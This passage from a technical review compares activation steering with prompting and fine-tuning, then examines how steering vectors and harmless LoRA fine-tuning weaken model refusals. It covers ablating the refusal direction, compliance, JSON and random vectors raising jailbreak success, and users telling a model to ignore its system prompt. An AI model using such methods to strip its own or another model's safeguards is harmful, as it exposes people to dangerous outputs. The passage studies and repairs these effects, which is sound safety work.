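Here m₀ is the strength that brings the activation closest to the region, while L and p control how quickly D falls on either side. The predicted curves are

preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility log-odds = β′D(m) + c′

The constant α measures how closely the steering direction matches the concept's direction. Utility has no such term, because Xu and colleagues assume the steering direction is roughly at right angles to whatever direction governs utility.

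For example, let α and β′ be 1, L be 16 and p be ½, and set the other constants to zero.

| Strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 3.88 |
| Utility | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the preference with little loss of utility, but doubling it from 8 to 16 raises the preference by only 8% and cuts the utility almost in half.

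The formulas fit the measured curves closely, usually explaining more than 95% of the variation. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, since m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths, and a formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also estimate the constants from the same curves, without measuring how far the activations have moved from the supposed familiar region. Leaving that region is a plausible cause of the trade-off, but this still needs a direct test.

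### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of these methods. It tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answers to unrelated instructions.

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, using 500 concepts per layer for two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 example answers that included it, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary answers.

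The test then ran as follows:

1. The steered model answered 10 new instructions at each of 14 strengths.
2. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency.
3. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five supplied the final score.

The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its three marks, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any mark makes the score 0, so a model that only repeats "apple tree" scores 0.

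The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model. The full fine-tuning score covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model because of the compute required.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
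| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. It was the only steering method that came close to matching fine-tuning. Prompting did best overall because of its results on the larger model, which follows instructions better. The other methods gained little or nothing from the larger model.

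A direction that detects a concept well can be poor at steering a model towards it. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. The linear probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, which matched the best methods, but it was close to the worst at steering. A probe only has to find some difference between the two groups of activations, and the model's later layers may make little use of that difference when generating the answer.

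With every steering method, raising the strength lowered the score for addressing the instruction. This agrees with the utility curves of Xu and colleagues but doesn't depend on their narrow definition of utility, because a judge scored the model's actual answers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That matters to a researcher studying how well a method finds concepts inside a model. For practical purposes the comparison is fair, because an operator can use that training too. A more serious limitation is that AxBench's concept labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Making a model more honest is a different task from making it mention apple trees, and the methods might rank differently on it.

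Efficiency is a weak argument for steering over prompting. In *On representation steering*, Wu points out that a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the KV cache in a 4,096-token conversation, and a smaller share as the conversation grows. A steering vector uses far less memory, but the saving is small compared with the resources needed to run the model.

### Better training for the same vectors

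The trained steering vector's score of 0.04 is surprisingly low for a method that optimises the vector directly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, by several of the same researchers, later trained the same kind of vector to make the example answers more probable, and it scored 0.66 and 0.57 on the two layers of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers had searched more systematically for good training settings and had varied the steering strength at random during training so that the vector would work at many strengths. The original ranking therefore reflected how well each method had been set up as well as what it could do.

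The paper's main contribution is a new training objective called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction, an answer y⁺ that includes the concept and an ordinary answer y. RePS trains the vector to do two opposite things:

- With the vector added, the model should prefer y⁺ to y.
- With the vector's direction removed from the activations, the model should prefer y to y⁺.

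For the first of these, the preference is

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y| stops the longer answer from being penalised for having more tokens. The weight β is larger when the original model assigns y⁺ a much lower probability than y, so unusual concepts get more weight. Training lowers the sum of −log σ(Δ), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a matching term for the case with the direction removed.

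A "reference-free" objective doesn't compare the edited model's probabilities with the original's. An earlier method, BiPO, does make this comparison, which pushes the edited model to stay close to the original. This works against the edit, because the original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on the 2B and 9B models.

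The table shows scores at the earlier of the two layers for the 2B and 9B models, and at a single layer for the two larger models.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector with RePS | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT with RePS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

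Scores are best compared within a column, because the two larger models were tested on only 100 concepts and could write much longer answers. RePS beat prompting only on the 2B model, and even there the RePS vector scored lower than the prompt at the later layer (0.61 against 0.73). On the two largest models the simple vector did better than LoRA or LoReFT, although the researchers suspect that both would improve with a more thorough search for training settings.

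Steering had a clearer advantage over prompting when users tried to override the intended behaviour. The researchers reversed the vectors to suppress a concept and compared this with a system prompt telling the model to avoid it. Prompting worked better when users didn't interfere. But when users told the 27B model to ignore its system prompt, the vector's suppression score was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. Larger models follow instructions more faithfully, including instructions to disregard earlier ones, but a user's message can't turn off the code that adds the vector. The test used 20 simple rules, and steering's advantage was smaller against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the rule being broken. Against that attack, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's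 message.

Xu and colleagues built their own objective, SPLIT, from the two quantities they had measured:

loss = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ is −log P(A₊), L₋ is −log P(A₋), and the λs and γ are weights. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. L₋ − L₊ is the preference log-odds, so the last term raises the preference until it reaches the target θ. In the restaurant example, the unsteered preference was 1.1, so with θ = 3 the last term would start at 1.9γ, fall to zero when the preference reached 3, and stay there at higher preferences.

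They tested SPLIT on ten AxBench concepts with eight test items each. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three marks.

| Model and edit | Mean difference | Ordinary training | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B: one weight matrix | | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B: LoRA | | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B: vector | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: one weight matrix | | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
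| Qwen 2.5 7B: LoRA | | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: vector | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

RePS scored slightly higher than SPLIT in two of the six rows, although Xu and colleagues write that SPLIT consistently beats the alternatives. Each model was tested on only 80 items, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, whichever method they favour. SPLIT's clearest gains were for Qwen's LoRA adapter and Gemma's vector.

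With the same objective, a single vector did about as well as an adapter or a new weight matrix, so the objective seems to matter more here than the kind of edit. Results on the psychopathy test also suggest this. Both models started at 50%, and the mean-difference vector raised this only to 53% for Gemma and 55% for Qwen, while trained vectors reached 88 to 99%. When a mean-difference vector fails, a trained vector at the same layer may still work.

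### Choosing better sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders did badly on AxBench partly because their feature labels describe the texts that activate each feature, and these descriptions may be a poor guide to what the feature makes the model write.

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had already tagged each post by topic. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They dropped features that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's original AxBench score but scored below prompting.

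They suggest that the autoencoders did worse in AxBench because it used one steering strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain the improvement. Better labels and stricter selection are more likely causes. Because only the 50 best matches were kept, the result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but it may not contain one for the concept an operator needs.

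Two other studies found that selection raised scores on AxBench's own measure. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher steering scores after selection on three models, with the largest relative gain on Gemma-2-2B and the smallest on Gemma-2-9B. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a language model to judge each feature from descriptions of both what activates it and how it affects the output. The researchers varied how many of 500 concepts the filter kept and measured the average steering score each time. The area under the resulting curve was 23.2% higher than without a filter, and 30.5% higher than with an earlier filter based only on a feature's effect on the output. These figures imply that the earlier filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

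However, the features averaged only 0.14 without selection, so a 23% improvement would bring the average to about 0.17, compared with 0.61 for the RePS vector at the same layer of the same model. Any concept whose feature is discarded for steering badly would still need a vector made in another way.

### When steering pushes the wrong way

Average scores can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for contrastive activation addition (CAA) in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they made vectors from 250 questions and tested them on 500 others.

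Steering towards a behaviour should raise the logit of the answer that shows it relative to the logit of the opposite answer. For about a third of all questions, steering lowered this difference instead. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, where steering did no better than chance.

A push in the wrong direction may not change the answer. If the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the model still prefers the same answer, but the question counts as a failure. The average gain can also be clearly positive despite many such failures. If two-thirds of questions gain 1 and the rest lose 0.5, the average gain is still 0.5.

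Tan and colleagues reported a similar share of failures in 2024 and concluded that success depends mainly on the dataset. Braun and colleagues found support for this when they made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but worked about equally well on average. A dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard with the others too.

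Two properties of the recorded activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is how closely the differences between paired activations agree with their average, which is used as the steering vector. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. If the differences are instead (4, 3) and (−2, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the similarities are 0.80 and −0.55. The steering vector then points away from the second pair's difference, so steering may backfire on similar questions.

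The other predictor is how much the two groups of activations overlap along the steering direction. If their averages are 4 apart, the groups barely overlap when the typical spread within each is 1, but overlap heavily when it is 4. With heavy overlap, an activation's position along the direction is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same method, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a straight line represents poorly.

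Both checks use activations that a programmer has to record anyway, so spotting a doubtful vector before using it takes little extra work. More examples make the average behind a vector more stable, but a stable average can still be a poor guide to individual questions. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those made from 200 or more were nearly identical.

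These results come from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues expect other fixed vectors to behave similarly, but are unsure about methods whose edit depends on the activation.

Their test questions also came from the same datasets as the examples, so a vector might do worse on text from elsewhere, though there is less evidence about this. Braun and colleagues offer a mild test, because they tried vectors from seven kinds of prompt on a single test format, and every kind had a positive average effect. AxBench also tests methods on instructions they have not seen. Conditional steering failed much more badly on maths problems, as an earlier section describes, but there the condition was triggered wrongly and the vector worked as intended.

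### Behaviours that suit a vector, and facts that don't

A fixed vector works well for changes that push every answer in the same direction. Ostermann and colleagues list published successes in changing sentiment, formality, emotional tone, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. But the type of behaviour only roughly predicts whether steering will work, because the result also depends on the examples used, the model and whether the vector was trained.

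A fixed steering vector probably can't teach a model a large set of new facts, such as the prices of 1,000 new products. Later layers can turn the vector into different outputs for different questions, but they can only use what the model's weights, the prompt and the vector contain, and none of these is likely to hold a thousand new prices. An adapter's gates can respond to a product's name and write something specific to it. A large enough collection of facts would probably need a high rank or full fine-tuning, since Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters fell behind as training went on. A company could also put the relevant prices in the prompt.

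A vector can sometimes supply a single fact. For example, Wang and colleagues trained vectors that connected the codename "City 12345" to a city the model already knew.

This account of facts is inferred from how the methods work, because neither AxBench nor the reliability studies test recall of new information. The gap is smaller on reasoning and maths, where the model already has much of the required knowledge. In experiments by Adila and colleagues, trained steering after each layer came close to full fine-tuning on these tasks.

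### Ostermann and colleagues' criteria

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. Specificity means changing the target behaviour without affecting others. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property under standard conditions, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. The table shows their ratings for three criteria relevant to the experiments above.

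| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 |
| Steering: mean difference | + | 0 | + |
| Steering: trained | + | + | + |
| Steering: sparse autoencoder | 0 | + | + |

These ratings summarise other people's papers. Ostermann and colleagues ran no experiments to check them and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

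Several of Ostermann and colleagues' ratings are hard to reconcile with the measurements. They give mean-difference steering a plus for reliability, which they define partly as stable behaviour when inputs vary, yet Braun and colleagues found that it shifted behaviour the wrong way on a third of questions. They give prompting only a zero, although it had the highest average score on AxBench. Their reason is that prompting is sensitive to phrasing, which could be true despite that score, because AxBench averages over instructions and doesn't test rewordings of the prompt.

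The plus for specificity is also doubtful at high strengths, where both utility and instruction-following fall. It may be fair at low strengths, where the utility curves are nearly flat, but tests of coherence and relevance don't measure whether an edit has weakened the model's refusals. A rating based on what studies commonly demonstrate may also favour steering, because researchers are more likely to publish vectors that worked. The rating for reversibility is better supported, since it follows from how hooks and unmerged adapters work.

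Ostermann and colleagues recommend updating the weights for broad, lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for temporary or context-specific changes. That is reasonable advice about convenience, but they did not test whether steering changes behaviour better than a prompt in those cases. A prompt can also be temporary and conditional, so it makes sense to try one first and use its results as the baseline a steering vector has to beat.

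## Weakened refusals as a side effect

Steering can make a model comply with dangerous requests more often, even when its answers remain coherent and relevant and its scores on general-knowledge tests don't drop. This can happen even when the developer made the steering vector from harmless examples and it has no apparent connection to safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data, including with LoRA, can have the same effect.

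### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the residual stream, the refusal direction, that strongly influences whether the model refuses. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

The direction is a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. The two groups could differ in many irrelevant ways, but the ablation and addition experiments show that the direction affects the model's answer.

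A vector made for some other purpose can weaken refusals if it points partly against the refusal direction. Suppose activations have two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3. A plain harmful request gives the activation (5, 1), and the same request disguised by a jailbreak gives (3.5, 1), so the model refuses both. A developer then adds a vector for a friendlier tone, (−1, 2). The plain request moves to (4, 3) and the disguised one to (2.5, 3), so the model still refuses the first but now answers the second, a change the developer would miss by testing only plain requests.

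*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Wollschläger and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, which argue that refusal depends on several directions rather than one. A vector at right angles to one refusal direction may therefore still point against another.

### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a developer might plausibly use in a product. The first was meant to stop needless refusals, and they made it by contrasting refusals with compliant answers to 100 harmless instructions. The second was meant to make the model write in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, and they made it from 400 instructions, each with and without a request for JSON. They applied both vectors to every request, unlike in conditional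 steering.

Both vectors did what they were made for. The table gives percentages of 100 test prompts.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, base model | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Harmless requests refused, with compliance vector | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Valid JSON, base model | 61 | 63 | 69 |
| Valid JSON, with JSON vector | 74 | 69 | 81 |

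Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, without disguising them. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 38.5%. That increase outweighs the benefit for a model that had refused only two in a hundred harmless requests. It is not very surprising, because nothing built into a vector that suppresses refusals limits its effect to the unjustified ones.

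The JSON vector raised Llama-2's ASR from 0% to 11.5% (46 of the 400 requests). This result is harder to anticipate because the vector's training examples concerned only the format of the answer.

Steering also made automated jailbreaks more effective. These programs repeatedly rewrite a harmful request based on the model's replies, and need no access to the steering vector. One of them, CoP, succeeded on 77% of requests against unsteered Llama-2, but on 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other programs also did better against the steered model, but they were tested on only 50 requests, and the smallest gain, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

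The measured damage depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. Xiong and colleagues used two automated judges to measure refusals of harmful requests from another collection, SorryBench. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model and judge | Base | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, RoBERTa judge | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral judge | 90 | 83 | 86 |
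| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RoBERTa judge | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral judge | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma-7B-it, RoBERTa judge | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma-7B-it, Mistral judge | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Refusals fell with either vector in every model, whichever judge scored the responses. But the unsteered Llama-3 refused either a quarter of the requests or most of them, depending on the judge, and the JSON vector looks much less harmful in the Mistral judge's scores. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. All three models also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since then.

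### How the first few words affect the rest

Why would a formatting vector weaken refusals? Xiong and colleagues build on a 2024 hypothesis by Qi and colleagues, called shallow safety alignment, that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the model opens with an apology, it usually goes on to refuse. If it opens in some other way, it tends to continue with an answer. The overall probability of a harmful answer is

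P(harmful) = P(refusing opening) × P(harmful after that opening) + P(other opening) × P(harmful after that opening)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer after 1% of refusing openings and 90% of other openings. If it opens with a refusal 98% of the time, it gives a harmful answer about 3% of the time. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, that figure rises to about 37%, even though the probabilities after each kind of opening haven't changed. A vector that steers the model towards JSON output could have this effect by making a bracket more likely than an apology as the first token.

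Xiong and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much steering changed the next-token probabilities at each position in 125 harmful answers written by another model. In both Llama-3 and Gemma, the change was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steering applied throughout the answer. A more direct test would steer only the opening tokens, or only the later ones, and compare how many harmful answers each produces.

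The second piece of evidence is weaker. Xiong and colleagues plotted Llama-3's activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 61% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58%. Yet according to the Mistral judge, the compliance vector lowered Llama-3's refusal rate by 56 percentage points and the JSON vector by only 3. Crossing the line is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will answer. The plotting method also distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues present the line only as an illustration.

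### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues tested whether a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They applied the vectors to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either alone or inside one of two simple, published jailbreak templates, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

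Steering changed the attack success rate (ASR) by between −50 and +57 percentage points, depending on the vector, model and template. On plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points, but steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its ASR from 4% to 42%. With a jailbreak, the steered model's ASR was 80%.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect the ASR. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the ASR, as one might expect, since it makes the model more agreeable. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

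Similarity to the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the ASR changed with the steering strength, m:

rate of change = [ASR(m = 1.5) − ASR(m = −1.5)] / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict this rate from the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The last two columns give the average size of the change in ASR, in percentage points, before and after the repair described below. All the figures are for the jailbreak template that had the clearer effect of the two.

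| Model | Slope of the line | R² | Average change in ASR | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The negative slopes mean that vectors pointing against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful. In Qwen 32B, the line predicts that a vector with 0.1 lower similarity than another will raise the ASR by 19 more points per unit of strength. Qwen 3B shows no relationship, but steering hardly changed its ASR under this template, so there was little variation to predict.

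An R² above 0.85 is impressive, but each line was probably fitted to only a few vectors. The correlation and p-value for Qwen 3B imply about nine.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering, but the evidence is mixed. Under this template, the average change was largest in the 14B model, and on plain requests the 32B model changed the least of the four Qwen models.

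To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed it from each steering vector before adding the vector to the activations:

v' = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, this turns the vector for a friendlier tone from (−1, 2) into (0, 2), and the model refuses the disguised request again.

In the real models, removing the overlap typically reduced the change in ASR by only 15 to 25%, so the overlap causes some of the effect, but most of it remains. The average includes vectors that had lowered the ASR, so removing the overlap also undoes some accidental gains in safety.

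The overlap predicts the effect well, yet removing it achieves little. One possible reason is that vectors pointing against this refusal direction also tend to point against others, and the repair removes only the overlap with this one. Another, which Li and colleagues suggest, is that later layers convert what remains of the vector into a change along the refusal direction.

The overlap also changes how often the models refuse harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, made the Qwen models refuse fewer of these requests. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points the other way, made the models refuse many more. A developer who finds that a new vector reduces needless refusals should therefore check whether it also reduces justified ones.

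### Random vectors

Overlap with the refusal direction can't explain every case, because random vectors can also weaken refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in 1,000 random directions and tested each direction on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models answered none of these requests without steering, but with random steering Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%.

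These vectors were long, at half to three-quarters of the average activation length, but Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1%. Someone who checked only the model's general abilities would have seen almost nothing wrong. The judge, another language model, counted incoherent answers as safe, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of its "harmful" verdicts.

The revised paper by Korznikov and colleagues gives a range of 1 to 13% for random steering, depending on the model and prompt. The first version, from September 2025, gave 2 to 27%, and some summaries still repeat those figures.

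Directions from a sparse autoencoder, which people choose for their recognisable meaning, were no safer. With them, Llama gave harmful answers at the same average rate of 4.6% across all 100 requests. Steering with one feature that represents modal verbs, such as "can" and "must", led the model to answer 35 of the requests. A feature that worked on one harmful request often failed on others, so a developer can't easily list the dangerous features in advance.

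Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful features were almost at right angles to the refusal direction. Li and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this, tested a different kind of vector. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. Adding a random vector three-quarters as long as the activation would therefore change the activation's component along the refusal direction by only about 1% of the activation's length, which is probably too little to matter.

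A more likely explanation is that a large push in almost any direction disrupts the computation that leads to a refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering did much less damage in late layers, where that computation may already be finished. Alternatively, later layers may turn the push into a change along the refusal direction, as happens with some vectors that cause emergent misalignment. Measuring the refusal direction in the layers after the edit would help decide between these explanations. In either case, a vector's low similarity to the refusal direction at the steered layer does not show that the vector is safe.

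### Safety loss from harmless fine-tuning

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken refusals before they studied the same problem in steering. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. According to Xiong and colleagues, Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on popular, harmless instruction datasets could unintentionally weaken that training.

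*Steering Awareness*, a more recent paper, describes training a LoRA adapter for a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so that the model could detect steering. The training also included ordinary instructions and answers, which should have helped preserve the model's normal behaviour. The researchers then gave the model 100 harmful requests, with and without a steering vector designed to make it comply. The table gives the percentage of requests it complied with.

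| Steering strength | Base model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 37 |
| 16 | 13 | 49 |
| 32 | 19 | 55 |

Without any steering, the adapter raised compliance from 1% to 23%. That is more than the strongest steering achieved on the base model, even though the vector was designed to weaken refusals and the adapter was not. The gap between the adapted model and the base model widened from 22 to 36 points as the steering grew stronger, so a developer who combines an adapter with a vector can't assume testing each separately is enough. An automatic judge scored the answers by looking for patterns in the text, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

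The secure-code adapter described earlier, which Cao and colleagues trained as a control, also weakened the refusals of Qwen3.5-27B, so the problem is not limited to the oldest and smallest models.

It's less clear why this happens. *Steering Awareness* suggests that LoRA training partly undoes the safety training. The hypothesis about opening tokens may explain why. If every training example starts by answering the user, training makes such openings more likely in general, and nothing in the data teaches the model to keep refusing.

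Training on preferences between answers can also weaken refusals, even when its purpose is to make the model refuse. Razin and colleagues (2025), as Xiong and colleagues summarise them, found that direct preference optimisation can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer while widening the gap between them. Suppose a model gives two refusals of a dangerous request probabilities of 10% and 8%, and training changes these to 6% and 1%. The preferred refusal is now six times as likely as the other, but the probability of all other answers, some of which may be harmful, has risen by 11 percentage points.

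These studies don't show whether steering or LoRA is safer in general, because they used different models, requests and judges, and their edits served different purposes. Cao and colleagues' secure-code control is the closest to a fair comparison, because the adapter and the steering vector came from the same harmless data. Only the adapter weakened refusals, but the control covered only one dataset and one model, and the vector left out part of what the adapter had learned. A better test would use both methods to teach a model the same harmless behaviour, such as writing JSON, adjust them until they produce that behaviour equally well, and then compare the model's answers to harmful requests.

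### Repairs for steering vectors

One remedy is to include refusals in the examples used to make a vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this with 50 harmless prompts paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In this experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) for plain HarmBench requests to Llama-3 was 36% with the original compliance vector, 5% with the new vector and 4% without steering. Under the CoP attack, the ASR was 93% with the original vector, 76% with the new one and 73% without steering.

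The new vector removed most of the damage, but this test can't show whether it still reduced refusals of harmless requests. Llama-3 refused 2% of these requests without steering, 1% with the new vector and 0% with the original, and each step is a difference of one request. Gemma, which refused 18% of harmless requests, would have been a better model to test.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested the same idea more broadly. They wanted to reduce "overrefusal", where a model refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For four of the methods, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, takes the overrefusal direction, removes its overlap with the direction for justified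 refusals, and ablates what is left.

They tested each model on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 prompts that each combined a harmful request with a published jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that look suspicious but that the model answered, and the percentage of harmful requests that it handled safely according to Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Changes are given in percentage points, as a range across the five methods.

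| Model | Harmless, answered: base | Change | Harmful, safe: base | Change | Jailbreak, safe: base | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | +4 to +10 | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 | +4 to +10 | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | +16 to +32 | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 | +9 to +18 | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

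Safety mostly held on plain harmful requests but fell under jailbreaks with every method on every model. Goyal and Daumé report that for Llama 3.1 8B it fell by 35 to 55% relative to its starting level of 55%, or by 19 to 30 percentage points.

The smallest fall, 5 points on Qwen, came from a trained vector that also lowered the model's MMLU score by 29 points. Partial orthogonalisation had the smallest fall on Gemma, at 10 points, but lost 25 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Like the repair that Li and colleagues tested, this result shows that removing one overlapping direction is not enough.

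Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations at layer 20. Plain harmful requests were easy to tell apart from harmless ones, but harmful requests with a jailbreak attached were much closer to the harmless group. A vector that makes the model comply more with requests in that region therefore also makes it comply more with disguised harmful requests. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the activation. Conditional steering could have the same problem, since a disguised request may also get past the condition.

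Developers could add known jailbreaks to the examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the repair might not work against new ones. A difference in attacks may also explain why Xiong and colleagues' repaired vector seemed to do better, with ASR rising only 3 points under attack. Their attack already succeeded so often against the unsteered model that ASR had less room to rise.

The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so more often and still answered well without a document, but irrelevant text in a document misled them more easily.

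### Repairs for adapters

With LoRA, developers can mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. Harmless examples alone may not be enough, because the ordinary instructions used in *Steering Awareness* did not prevent the loss of safety.

Another option is to change the adapter after training. Safe LoRA, a method that Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares a model's weights from before and after its safety training. The difference, V, shows which directions the safety training wrote to. In layers where the adapter's change BA departs too far from these directions, Safe LoRA replaces it with its projection onto them:

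ΔW = C(BA), where C is proportional to VVᵀ

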